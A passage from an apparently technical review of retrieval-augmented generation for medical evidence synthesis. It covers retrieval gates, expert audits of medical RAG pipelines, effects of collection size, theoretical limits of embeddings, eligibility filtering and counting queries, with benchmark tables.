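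For the 7B model in Pandey's experiment, a perfect gate (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) would turn the loss of 3 points into a gain of 6.5. An imperfect gate still produces a net gain if it searches more than about 1.46 times as often for unknown questions as for known ones (9.5 / 6.5). With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, the net gain is 1.4 points. This calculation assumes that *G* and *L* stay the same for the questions the gate selects, which may not hold if the gate tends to misclassify particular kinds of question.

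A gate can estimate the model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and treating agreement among them as a sign that the model knows the fact. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* finds that it takes at least four samples to separate facts a model knows well from those it knows only weakly. Only the small share of facts that the model knows at all requires this many, so a system can take a few samples at first and more only when the result is unclear. In the paper, this reduced the sampling needed to label facts by a factor of two to three compared with taking eight samples for every fact.

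A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement among its samples does not prove the answer is right. Sampling may take longer than the search it avoids. On Pandey's hardware, an embedding search took about 230 milliseconds and a keyword search took 3.5. The main reason for a gate is to keep added passages from changing answers the model already knows, not to save time.

Other designs make the retrieval decision while the model is writing. Self-RAG trains a model to produce special tokens that signal when it should retrieve, and FLARE generates new search queries as the answer develops. Pandey objects that such methods may reduce distraction but do not help a small model use the passages it receives. The formula supports this objection, since it implies that the 7B model would answer only 25% of the questions correctly even with a perfect gate.

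A gate can also act after the search, by checking whether the passages are good enough. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. Checking this does not require the correct answer, so a system can do it for questions whose answers are not yet known. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, which indicates that Paris is the one in France.

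To automate the check, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts, they found that 55.4% came with insufficient passages.

Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose the correct answers that the models still gave to 35% to 62% of such questions, so the researchers combined the sufficiency check with the model's confidence. For models that were cheap to query, they sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge each as correct or incorrect. For commercial models, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then combined the sufficiency and confidence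 signals into a probability that the answer was wrong, and the system declined to answer when that probability was too high.

Declining more often raises accuracy among the remaining answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the gate declines 30 of which 20 would have been wrong, the model gives 50 right answers out of 70, or 71%, but loses 10 right answers. Joren and colleagues compared gates at the same share of questions answered. Adding the sufficiency check to a gate based on confidence alone improved accuracy by more than 5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA when it answered about 70% of the questions, and by more than 10 points for Google's smaller Gemma 27B when it answered only the questions it was surest of. The check did not improve accuracy for Gemma on MuSiQue, where overall accuracy was only 18.4%.

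These gains are useful but modest, and they come from 2024 models. The gate decided only whether to answer. The researchers note that the same check could trigger another search, but they did not test this. The 2026 evidence covers parts of the problem, such as the resources needed to measure what a model knows, but does not yet show how well a complete gate works with a current model.

Evidence synthesis also needs more than a sufficient context. A sufficient context can be false, and *MedMeta* (2026) notes that models often combine false text without checking it against what they know. It can also be badly incomplete. If a user asks whether exercise slows memory loss in dementia and the search returns 5 of 17 eligible trials, those five can support a plausible answer, so the context counts as sufficient even though the other twelve might reverse the conclusion. Joren and colleagues tested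 only questions with short factual answers and acknowledge that results may differ for summaries. A review also requires knowing how many of the eligible studies the search found.

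## Finding and choosing the right passages

A RAG system can lose a piece of evidence at three points. The search may miss the passage that contains it, the model may rely on other retrieved passages instead, or the model may choose the right passage but omit or misstate the fact in its answer. A score for the final answer does not separate these failures, although they need different remedies. For example, improving the search does little if the model does not use the passages it retrieves.

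In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (posted November 2025, revised December 2026), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts check each step. The experts made 80,482 annotations on 200 queries and 800 responses.

### An expert check of each step

Half of the queries came from patients who had written to physicians on an online consultation platform, and half were practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every query with and without retrieval. The search covered 23.9 million PubMed articles, Wikipedia, 18 textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a medical reference work. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on PubMed searches, ranked the passages, and the language model received the top 16. The team chose this setup, which it calls conventional RAG, after surveying 35 published medical systems.

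The team judged passages against "must-have statements", the individual facts that an adequate answer to a query has to contain. Clinicians had already marked these for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from expert-written explanations, and it agreed with a medical student on 81% of the 293 statements checked. A passage counted as relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement, so a passage on the right topic could still be irrelevant.

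Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with these statements, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the responses. Each judge saw all four responses to a query in random order, without the reference lists and without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. This removes the concern about blinding in Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's comparison.

The largest loss occurred in the first step, retrieval. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, about three or four per query, and 31% of queries had no relevant passages in the top 16. Together, all the retrieved passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements.

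GPT-4o and Llama then selected poorly from the passages they received. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, and GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received. The passages that GPT-4o cited supported 30.6% of the must-have statements, and those that Llama cited supported 22.1%. Of every 100 must-have statements, the search missed about 59, and poor selection lost another 10 with GPT-4o or 19 with Llama. These figures count only cited passages, and a model may use a passage without citing it, so the true loss at selection could be smaller.

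The answers got slightly worse with retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's responses that contained no false statement fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, or by 12 responses out of 200. The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.51). Completeness, the share of must-have statements that a response covered, fell by up to 5.3 percentage points.

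A similarity search can retrieve passages that share a question's vocabulary but don't answer it, even from a very large collection. For a query about whether poison ivy is contagious, one search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its response. In another response, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study that had used this dose to examine how the body processes the drug but had not addressed safety.

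### Following single facts

Kim and colleagues also linked errors in the responses to earlier steps. Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were less often factual. To study omissions, they sorted the must-have statements into three groups by what had happened to the supporting evidence: retrieved and cited, retrieved but not cited, and not retrieved. They then compared how well the same model covered these statements with and without retrieval.

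With retrieval, completeness rose for statements whose evidence the model had both received and cited, but fell in the other two groups. The models left out facts that they had included when they answered without retrieval, so the displacement effect also appears in long medical answers.

Part of this pattern follows from how the team formed the groups. A model that omits a fact has no reason to cite a passage for it, so omissions tend to land in the "not cited" group whatever caused them. This problem does not affect the statements whose evidence the search never retrieved, because the search finished before the model wrote anything. The fall in that group is therefore better evidence that an incomplete set of passages leads a model to leave out things it knows.

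Omissions are also hard to spot. A reader can check a cited sentence against its source, but a fluent answer looks complete even when it leaves out an important contraindication.

### Repairing the search and the selection

The team then tested two established remedies, one for each of the early losses. In query reformulation, the model first answers the question without retrieval. The system removes the references from this draft and uses the remaining reasoning and answer as the search query. The draft may name a disease, drug or test that the original question only implies, so it can match passages that the question would miss. The model then writes its final answer from the original question and the new passages.

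The second remedy is an evidence filter. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 expert-labelled query-passage pairs to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a passage contains supporting evidence. The filter checks the top 256 passages and gives the model the highest-ranked ones it accepts. If it rejects all of them, the model answers without passages.

Filtering is difficult even with this training. On queries held back from training, the filter reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for Llama without the extra training and 0.44 for GPT-4o. General-purpose models are apparently poor at identifying whether a passage contains a required medical fact, at least when given only an instruction.

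Reformulation contributed more than filtering. On questions from five medical benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.9% correctly without retrieval and 56.0% with conventional RAG. The filter alone raised accuracy to 57.8%, reformulation alone to 58.7%, and the two together to 60.5%. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version gained 2.4 points over no retrieval with reformulation alone and 2.6 points with both. This fits the earlier finding that search loses far more evidence than selection does.

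Reformulation makes the search depend on the model's first guess, so a wrong guess can lead to passages that support it. In one pediatric case, the draft favoured parvovirus B19 infection, so the search did not retrieve evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a disease spread by ticks.

Experts checked the repaired pipeline, running the smaller Llama model, on 27 published clinical cases. The top eight passages covered 41.1% of the must-have statements, up from 33.6%, and 63.7% of the cited passages were relevant, up from 49.0%. But in 6 of the 27 cases, none of the top eight passages was relevant, compared with 5 for conventional RAG.

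### Nine models with and without the repairs

The main test of the repairs used 2,374 questions from the five benchmarks, none of which the team had used for training or tuning. The table lists nine models in order of accuracy without retrieval. Figures in brackets are changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | RAG with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
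| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 (+2.1) | 60.5 (+6.6) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 66.7 (+0.7) | 68.6 (+2.6) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 (−0.3) | 73.3 (+3.1) |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4 | 70.3 (−1.1) | 72.0 (+0.6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 (−1.4) | 73.3 (+1.3) |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 (+0.2) | 76.2 (+0.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 (−0.7) | 77.8 (+1.5) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 (−2.0) | 77.2 (−1.0) |
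| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 (−2.6) | 81.5 (−1.0) |

Conventional RAG lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models. The repaired version beat conventional RAG for all nine, and it beat no retrieval for all but the two strongest. GPT-5.4 still scored lower than it did without retrieval, but the 95% confidence interval of the difference runs from −2.3 to 0.3 points, so the repairs may only have undone the harm from conventional RAG.

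The pattern was stronger on 1,278 Clinical Challenges, diagnostic cases published in JAMA Network journals. Conventional RAG lowered the scores of all four models tested, by 0.3 points for Llama 8B, 0.7 for Llama 70B, 2.2 for GPT-4o and 5.0 for GPT-5.4. With the repairs, the first three models scored 5.0, 3.5 and 2.0 points above their unaided scores, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 point below its unaided 85.4%.

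Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already have most of the established knowledge that these collections contain and these questions test. This is plausible, and they found that removing the few questions that models seemed to have memorised hardly changed the results. But if they are right, the finding applies only to that kind of knowledge. The benchmarks seldom include questions about a guideline that changed last month or a hospital's own protocol, which a strong model would need to look up.

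The team did use one set of private data, 2,019 dermatology consultations from the Yale New Haven Health System. The models read the notes and listed likely diagnoses. Llama 8B put a documented diagnosis first in about 44% of cases without retrieval, 52% with conventional RAG and 54.7% with the repairs. Llama 70B rose from about 59% to 64.0% with the repairs. The records could not leave the hospital system's computers, so the team did not run GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 on them. It remains unknown whether retrieval would help the strongest models with private data.

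Dermatologists also reviewed the smaller Llama model's lists for 40 of these cases, without knowing which approach had produced each list. The model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases, equally often without retrieval, with conventional RAG and with the repairs.

### Larger collections

The size of the collection also affects the search. *MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) measured this by keeping the questions the same and changing only the number of documents, which were invented records of a fictional company. GPT-5.4 answered 400 questions from collections of 20, 60 and 250 million tokens. In one condition it read what the search had retrieved, at most 4,096 tokens. In the other, an oracle condition, it read the gold evidence, the sources that the benchmark's designers had marked as supporting the answer.

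The researchers used two kinds of index. The lighter one stores each passage with short statements extracted from it, and the fuller one adds higher-level summaries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Index | Evidence | 20 million | 60 million | 250 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | Gold | 82.50 | 84.00 | 82.25 |
| Lighter | Retrieved | 84.00 | 78.25 | 73.50 |
| Fuller | Gold | 85.75 | 85.00 | 83.75 |
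| Fuller | Retrieved | 70.25 | 66.00 | 56.25 |

As the collection grew, accuracy with retrieved evidence fell by 10.5 points with the lighter index and by 14 points with the fuller one. Accuracy with gold evidence hardly changed, which is nearly guaranteed because the model receives the same sources whatever the size of the collection. GPT-5.4 answered more than 80% of the questions when it had the right sources, so the decline with retrieved evidence comes from the search. The gold scores also give an idea of the noise, since they should not depend on the index but differ by up to three points between the two.

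At 20 million tokens, the lighter index showed no measurable loss compared with gold evidence, but at 250 million it scored nearly nine points lower. Over the same range, the share of the right documents the search found fell from 84.0% to 66.8%. Most of the results in *MEGAMEM* come from single runs, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used the same benchmark and found that the loss depends on the search method. They enlarged the collection in 28 steps from 1,144 to 511,959 documents, keeping the same questions, relevant documents and deliberately misleading documents. With BM25, a keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, the score for correct and complete answers fell from 74.7 to 50.5. With an embedding search, it fell from 58.1 to 29.9.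 An agent that browsed the files without ranked search started highest, at 77.4, and ended at 30.7.

The agent's problem was finding documents. In a follow-up on 150 of the questions, it found at least one relevant document in the full collection for only 39.0% of them, compared with 71.6% for BM25. With BM25 as its search tool, the same agent scored 90.1 on the smallest collection and 69.4 on the largest, well ahead of either method alone. Repeated searching therefore reduces the loss if each search ranks the whole collection.

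BM25's lead over embeddings may not carry over to medicine. Questions about a company's records often contain exact names and ticket titles that a keyword search can match, and the misleading documents were similar in meaning to the right ones, which makes it hard for embeddings to tell them apart. Medical authors use several names for one condition, so reviewers write long lists of synonyms for their searches.

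Both of these experiments were designed to add only documents irrelevant to the questions, but real collections also take in useful material. *Less LLM, More Documents* (2025) added documents that could supply answers, and the retrieved passages contained the correct answer more often as the collections grew. A review team that adds a second database gets some eligible trials and many irrelevant papers, so its search could improve or get worse, depending on the mix and on how well the search ranks papers.

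### Questions that need every source

A system can often answer the questions in these tests from part of the evidence, but a synthesis needs all the eligible studies. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested retrieval on 2,255 questions about news, each of which depends on two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the required facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

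Wang and colleagues found the same gap in their smallest collection, where the top five BM25 passages included some of the relevant text for 94.7% of the answerable questions but all of it for only 56.4%. A system can therefore pass a test of whether it found something relevant and still miss most of what the answer needs.

The chance of finding every source falls quickly as the number of sources grows. If a search finds each source with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* of them with probability $r^n$. When *r* is 90%, the search has an 81% chance of finding both of two sources, but only a 2% chance of finding all of 38, which is about the average number of included studies reported in the meta-analyses that Xie and colleagues collected. Real misses are not independent, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

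Retrieving more passages finds more of the required facts but leaves more work for the later steps. In Banerjee and colleagues' sample of 50 of the news questions, the top ten passages contained all the required facts for 28% of questions, and the top 200 did so for 90%. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 60% to 76%, but with 200 passages it both answered correctly and cited every supporting line in only 22% of cases. When the researchers gave it the complete source articles mixed with 20 irrelevant ones, it answered 86% of the questions correctly, but that figure rose only to 28%. Search is the larger obstacle to a correct answer here, but the model also does not reliably report all the evidence its answer depends on, which a reviewer would need.

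A synthesis can tolerate missing studies better than the 2% figure suggests, provided that the misses are random. If a search finds a random half of a set of equally precise trials, the combined estimate will have a confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide but will still be right on average. If the search tends to miss a particular kind of trial, such as small ones or those whose abstracts barely mention the outcome, the estimate will be biased and the confidence interval will not reflect the bias. Question-answering tests measure how much evidence a system misses, but they do not measure whether the missed evidence points in a different direction, which matters more for a meta-analysis.

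The strongest models' results on the medical tests also transfer poorly to evidence synthesis, since a model that can answer exam questions unaided may still know few of the individual trials. The losses at search and selection are more likely to carry over, because a synthesis system also has to search for and select passages.

Tests on scientific literature show losses of a similar size. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) asks systems to find the papers that inspired a piece of new research. The top 100 results of a ranked search included 70% of these papers. Two agents that searched repeatedly found almost none of the other 30%. Of the right papers in the top 100, they kept only 57% and 48% near the top of their own rankings, so they ended up with roughly 40% and 34% of the papers they should have found. In one case, the search ranked two of the right papers first and fifth. Both agents retrieved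 them at the first attempt, but one agent then dropped one and the other dropped both.

*TaxoBench* (2026) tested seven deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. The best one found 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys. Three newer agents found at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Low recall on this test partly reflects the experts' taste, since other experts might have cited different papers. Taste matters less in a systematic review, because written criteria determine which studies belong.

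## Applying eligibility rules and other structured constraints

Reviewers who fix their criteria in advance expect every included study to meet all of them. A similarity search doesn't check this and returns the top *k* passages even if none comes from an eligible study, so a separate step has to apply the criteria.

### Why similarity does not enforce a condition

Given the earlier request for trials of aerobic exercise against usual care, a retriever may rank a trial that used stretching classes as its comparator above an eligible trial whose abstract is mostly about sleep. The wrong comparator makes the first trial ineligible under the protocol but lowers its score only slightly.

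Quantities cause similar problems. If the protocol requires at least six months of follow-up, a trial that followed patients for 24 weeks falls about two weeks short, but an embedding model is unlikely to place "24 weeks" and "26 weeks" far apart. A publication date may appear only in the article's record, not in the passage.

When a query contains a negation, the search can return the papers the user wanted to exclude. The query "exercise trials that did not include people with mild cognitive impairment" mentions mild cognitive impairment, which brings the query closer to papers about that condition. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of contrasting queries, each with its own correct document. A model scores on a pair only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the negation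 ranks the documents the same way for both queries, so it gets one wrong and scores zero.

*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sasidharan, 2026) reports this weakness in biomedical searches for papers that contradict a claim. Elaborate embedding methods reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, roughly the score if the first correct paper always came 43rd. Filtering the results improved these searches, but the system then found fewer of the papers that support a claim.

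*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that two small models did about 9% worse on a general search benchmark when they also trained on near misses than with standard training alone. It points out that a single cosine score has to express both what a text is about and details such as who did what to whom.

Another option is to handle the exclusion outside the embedding. *E-SENS* (2026) splits a query into the wanted part and the excluded part, scores passages against both, and penalises those that match the excluded part. This works only if the software splits the query correctly, and the penalty lowers the ranking of matching passages without guaranteeing their removal.

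### The limit on what embeddings can represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked whether vectors of a given length can return every set of documents that a user might want. Write the right answers as a table *M* with one row per query and one column per document, containing +1 for a relevant document and −1 for an irrelevant one. A search with vectors of *d* numbers produces its own table of scores, whose rank (the number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding) is at most *d*. The sign rank of *M* is the smallest rank of any table whose entries have the same signs. The smallest dimension that ranks every relevant document above every irrelevant one is either the sign rank or one less:

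$$\text{rank}_{\pm}(M) - 1 \;\le\; d_{\min} \;\le\; \text{rank}_{\pm}(M)$$

Suppose there are three trials, A, B and C, and three queries that each need a different pair:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} +1 & +1 & -1 \\ +1 & -1 & +1 \\ -1 & +1 & +1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With one number per vector, the trials lie on a line, and a query can rank them only from left to right or from right to left. The middle trial is always in the top two, so no query can return just the outer pair. With two numbers, the trials can be placed at 120-degree intervals around a circle. A query halfway between A and B has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them and −1 with C, and the other pairs can be retrieved the same way. Two dimensions are therefore enough, and the sign rank here is 2.

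This bound turns out to be weak. If every possible set of *k* documents is the right answer to some query, the sign rank depends only on *k*. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, give it as 2*k* + 1 for all but very small collections. A search for any 20 studies would therefore need only about 40 dimensions, even among a billion articles. But the gaps between right and wrong documents could be too small for a computer to represent. For this reason, Weller and colleagues moved the sign-rank proof to an appendix, and their main result now requires a margin. Every relevant document must score at least 2γ above every irrelevant one. Each of the possible sets then needs its own query vector, these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number fit into *d* dimensions. For *n* documents this gives

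$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

Weller and colleagues treat γ = 0.1 as typical. For sets of 17 articles from a collection the size of *MetaSyn*'s (140,585 articles), the formula gives a minimum of about 70 dimensions. Common embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so the bound does not prevent a search from returning a typical review's studies.

The paper's larger figures, such as 3,296 dimensions for every set of 1,000 among a million documents, are less worrying than they look. Bangachev and colleagues show that the largest possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, however many dimensions there are. For *k* = 1,000 that is 0.016, so no embedding could reach a margin of 0.1. They also prove that a dimension proportional to $k \log(n/k)$ is necessary and sufficient for the best margin, so the required dimension grows slowly with the size of the collection.

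Real single-vector models nevertheless fail on very simple requests. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two right answers, and together the questions cover nearly every pair of 46 people. The best single-vector model placed only 18.9% of the right documents in its top 100, and several placed fewer than 10%. BM25, a keyword search method, placed 93.6%. In a version with only the 46 relevant documents, no single-vector model put more than 54.3% of the right ones in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 documents in its prompt.

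BM25 succeeded because the questions and documents used the same words. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one embedding model. A medical keyword search without lists of synonyms would have the same weakness.

The number of dimensions does not explain the failure on the small version, since Weller and colleagues could fit its pairs into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, 2026) trace the problem to the step that turns a question into a vector. They left the document vectors unchanged and used the right answers to compute a good query vector for each question. These vectors achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets. Query vectors from real models rarely exceeded 50% recall and were often below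 25%. Extra training barely helped with new questions. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, one model reached 98% recall on the questions it had trained on and about 25% on the others.

Eligibility rules may be harder than either set of questions, because they combine several requirements. ANDOR, a benchmark that Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, built from invented clothing descriptions, has this structure. A query names seven to nine categories, such as colour and material, and several acceptable values for each. If $C_q$ is the set of categories in the query, $A_q(c)$ the acceptable values for category *c* and $V_d(c)$ the values in document *d*, then

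$$d \text{ is relevant} \iff \text{for every } c \in C_q,\; V_d(c) \cap A_q(c) \neq \emptyset$$

A reviewer's database search, with its lists of synonyms, has the same form. Like the trial with the stretching classes, many of the wrong products in ANDOR fail in only one category.

Multi-vector search did much better on this benchmark. It keeps a vector for each token, matches each query vector with the most similar document vector, and averages the results, so each missing requirement affects the score separately. Agarwal and colleagues tested both kinds of search within one model, Jina Embeddings v4, after training them together. Multi-vector search had 62% higher recall in the top 100, in relative terms, and about double the recall in the top two. Both kinds did worse when each category had more acceptable values. The benchmark's product descriptions state every relevant attribute, while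 an abstract may not mention its comparator.

### Four ways to check the conditions

The simplest method is a metadata filter, which removes records that fail a condition such as "year ≥ 2015" before the search ranks the rest. Filtering after the search can leave fewer than *k* articles unless the system retrieves more.

Xie and colleagues measured the benefit of a date filter on *MetaSyn*, replacing articles published after the year each review's search ended with the next-ranked ones. Recall in the top 20 rose from 53.5% to 66.4%, and precision from 34.0% to 43.9%. Some of this gain is specific to the benchmark, because a trial published after the review may meet every criterion but counts as wrong, since the reviewers could not have included it. Someone who wants the latest evidence would want to keep that trial.

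Filters depend on complete data fields. Xie and colleagues kept articles with no recorded year, since removing them would have treated a missing year as an ineligible one. They left the year filter out of their main comparison because some reviews gave no clear end date and because an article's online publication, journal issue and database entry can fall in different years.

Most PICOS conditions have no ready-made field, so a system has to create one. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025), in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, describe a way to do this called S-RAG. A language model reads 12 documents and 10 example questions and proposes the columns of a table, each with a type, a description and example values. The model then reads every document and fills in one row for each, while ordinary code checks that the values have the right type. When a question arrives,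 the model translates it into SQL. For trials, the result might be:

```sql
SELECT title FROM trials
WHERE design = 'randomised'
  AND comparator = 'usual care'
  AND follow_up_weeks >= 26
  AND year >= 2015;
```

The database applies these conditions exactly, so any mistake comes from translating them into a query or from the rows. Errors in the rows can be hard to see. In a table of company finances, the column description for capital expenditure did not specify a unit, so S-RAG recorded 1 for two firms when one figure meant a million and the other a billion. A column for length of follow-up could mix weeks and months in the same way.

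A classifier can do similar work by deciding whether a study meets each PICOS condition. Its errors multiply. Suppose five classifiers each recognise 95% of the studies that meet their condition, and their errors are independent. The share of eligible studies that pass all five is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

The system would lose about four of 17 eligible studies. The loss could be as low as 5% if all five classifiers tended to fail on the same badly written abstracts, and it would be 25% if their errors never fell on the same study.

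Suppose each classifier also wrongly passes 5% of the studies that fail its condition. A near miss, which fails only one condition, then passes all five classifiers with probability $0.05 \times 0.95^4$, or about 4%. Strict filtering therefore removes about 96% of near misses but loses almost a quarter of the eligible studies. Keeping any study that passes at least four of the five classifiers retains about 98% of the eligible studies but also 82% of the near misses. This looser rule makes sense only if a person or a stronger model reads the remaining studies.

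The last method is to screen each candidate with a language model. The model receives the written criteria and one title and abstract, and decides whether to include the study, ideally with a reason. This is the closest to what human reviewers do. The model can recognise that "treatment as usual" and "standard care" may describe the same comparator, which an exact database match would miss. But it must judge every candidate separately and still apply all the conditions correctly.

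### Counts and claims of absence

Answering "How many trials compared exercise with usual care?" requires checking every record in the collection. A model that receives only the top *k* passages cannot give that number, and it cannot infer from 20 irrelevant passages that no relevant study exists.

Koshorek and colleagues tested questions of this kind on two collections, one of 350 invented hotel pages that no model could have seen in training and one of 22 Wikipedia articles about football World Cups. The table shows the percentage of answers that an LLM judge marked correct.

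| System | Hotels | World Cup |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, no documents | 4.9 | 71.2 |
| o3 with the top 40 passages | 33.1 | 67.6 |
| S-RAG, columns proposed by the model | 51.8 | 76.9 |
| S-RAG, columns supplied by the researchers | 89.9 | 85.6 |

On the World Cup questions, o3 did slightly better without documents than with ordinary retrieval. Part of the reason may be that, when the researchers supplied passages, they told o3 to use only that text. But the passages were also incomplete. When asked for the average number of goals per tournament, o3 received figures for only 13 of the 22 tournaments. It averaged those and answered 133.8, when the right answer was 123.6. Nothing in the prompt indicated that nine tournaments were missing.

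On the hotel pages, where the model could not rely on its training, retrieval raised the score from about 5% to 33%, and a full table with good columns raised it to 90%. The columns accounted for most of the gap between the two versions of S-RAG. On questions about long financial reports, the version with columns proposed by the model scored 23.4%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary retrieval. Koshorek and colleagues estimate that preparing good columns takes a few hours, which is little time in a review that takes months.

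In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with academic papers. They used AGGBench, which has 362 questions such as "How many datasets are used for multi-hop question answering?", based on 45 papers about graph-based retrieval mixed in with many unrelated documents. With GPT-4o-mini, a top-*k* system retrieved 0.8% of the passages needed for the counts. Agents that searched repeatedly found at most 4.4%. The agents did not track which passages they had discarded in earlier steps, so they tended to filter out too much.

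The researchers' own system, DFA, is not limited to a fixed number of passages. It first clarifies ambiguous wording, then narrows the collection with keyword and fuzzy matching. It keeps each intermediate set so it can go back if a filter removes too much. A model then checks the remaining passages in batches and merges duplicates. DFA found 21.1% of the evidence with GPT-4o-mini and 49.0% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Without the unrelated documents, it found 62.3% with GPT-4o-mini.

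Accuracy on the counts is misleading here. The top-*k* system missed the true number by 2.3 on average, compared with 3.2 for DFA and 3.7 for the model without documents, although it retrieved almost none of the evidence. More than half of the right answers are five or less, so a small guess is seldom far off. Scoring only the number does not distinguish a count from a guess, so a reviewer should ask for the list of items counted.

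*ScalableRAG* (2026) takes a similar approach to DFA, letting a model narrow the collection to an exact set of documents and then run operations on the whole set, such as adding up a value or extracting a list from each document. The baseline, ordinary RAG, dropped from 28.5 to 16.3 on one quality measure when the collection grew fiftyfold, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

Checking every record also creates errors of its own. Suppose a checker recognises a share *s* of the eligible records and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others. With *E* eligible records among *N*, the expected count is

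$$sE + f(N - E)$$

If 17 of 140,585 studies are eligible, a system with *s* = 0.77 and *f* = 0.001 would find about 13 of them and wrongly include 141 others. It would therefore report nine times the true number, despite being wrong about only one ineligible record in a thousand. If a broad search first reduces the collection to 1,000 candidates, the number of wrong inclusions falls to about one, but the search will miss some eligible studies. It is best to use a search that misses very little, then strictly check everything it returns.

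If errors are independent, the chance that the checker misses every eligible study, leading to a false claim that none exist, is $(1-s)^E$. At *s* = 0.77, this is 23% when there is one eligible study and about 1% when there are three. "No studies found" is therefore least reliable when few eligible studies exist, which is also when a single trial would matter most. The expert-compared system's SQL tool and its rule of listing the filters behind a null result make that answer easier to check, but they don't reduce the chance that it is wrong.

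### MetaSyn: from search to final list

MetaSyn is the most complete recent test of whether AI systems can carry out these steps for real reviews. The results come from a held-out test set of 86 of its 422 meta-analyses, which have an average of 19.5 included articles in the collection. For each meta-analysis, systems received the question in PICO form and searched all 140,585 articles.

In its top 100 results, BM25 found 64.6% of the articles that the reviewers had included, and a general embedding model found 77.8%. An embedding model trained on other reviews found 84.2% in its top 100 and 91.7% in its top 200. But the reviewers had included only 8.4% of those 200 articles, or about 17 per review.

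Xie and colleagues examined why 1,135 articles ranked in the top 20 although the published reviews did not include them. About 15% were reviews or similar syntheses, and 3% were protocols or other publications without results. A filter on publication type could remove most of these. Ruling out the remaining 82% generally required someone to compare the eligibility criteria with the abstract or full text.

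The hardest cases involved conditions that titles rarely state. One review examined how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes. Another combined observational studies, randomised trials and genetic studies of the effects of salt. The best search found fewer than 30% of each review's included articles in its top 100 results.

Most of the right articles missing from the reports were lost after the search. In one-pass RAG, a model received the titles and abstracts of the top 200 articles, the review's criteria and the date limits, and wrote a report in a single call. Recall and precision here refer to the articles listed in that report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest recall, listing 51.2% of the right articles, and GPT-5.4 listed 48.4%. To check whether better search would help, the researchers ran oracle tests that put the right articles first or supplied only those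 articles.

| System | Articles supplied | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass RAG, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary ranking | 48.4 | 76.5 |
| One-pass RAG, GPT-5.4 | Right articles first | 48.6 | 77.0 |
| One-pass RAG, GPT-5.4 | Right articles only | 48.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-5.4 | Ordinary ranking | 30.3 | 76.7 |
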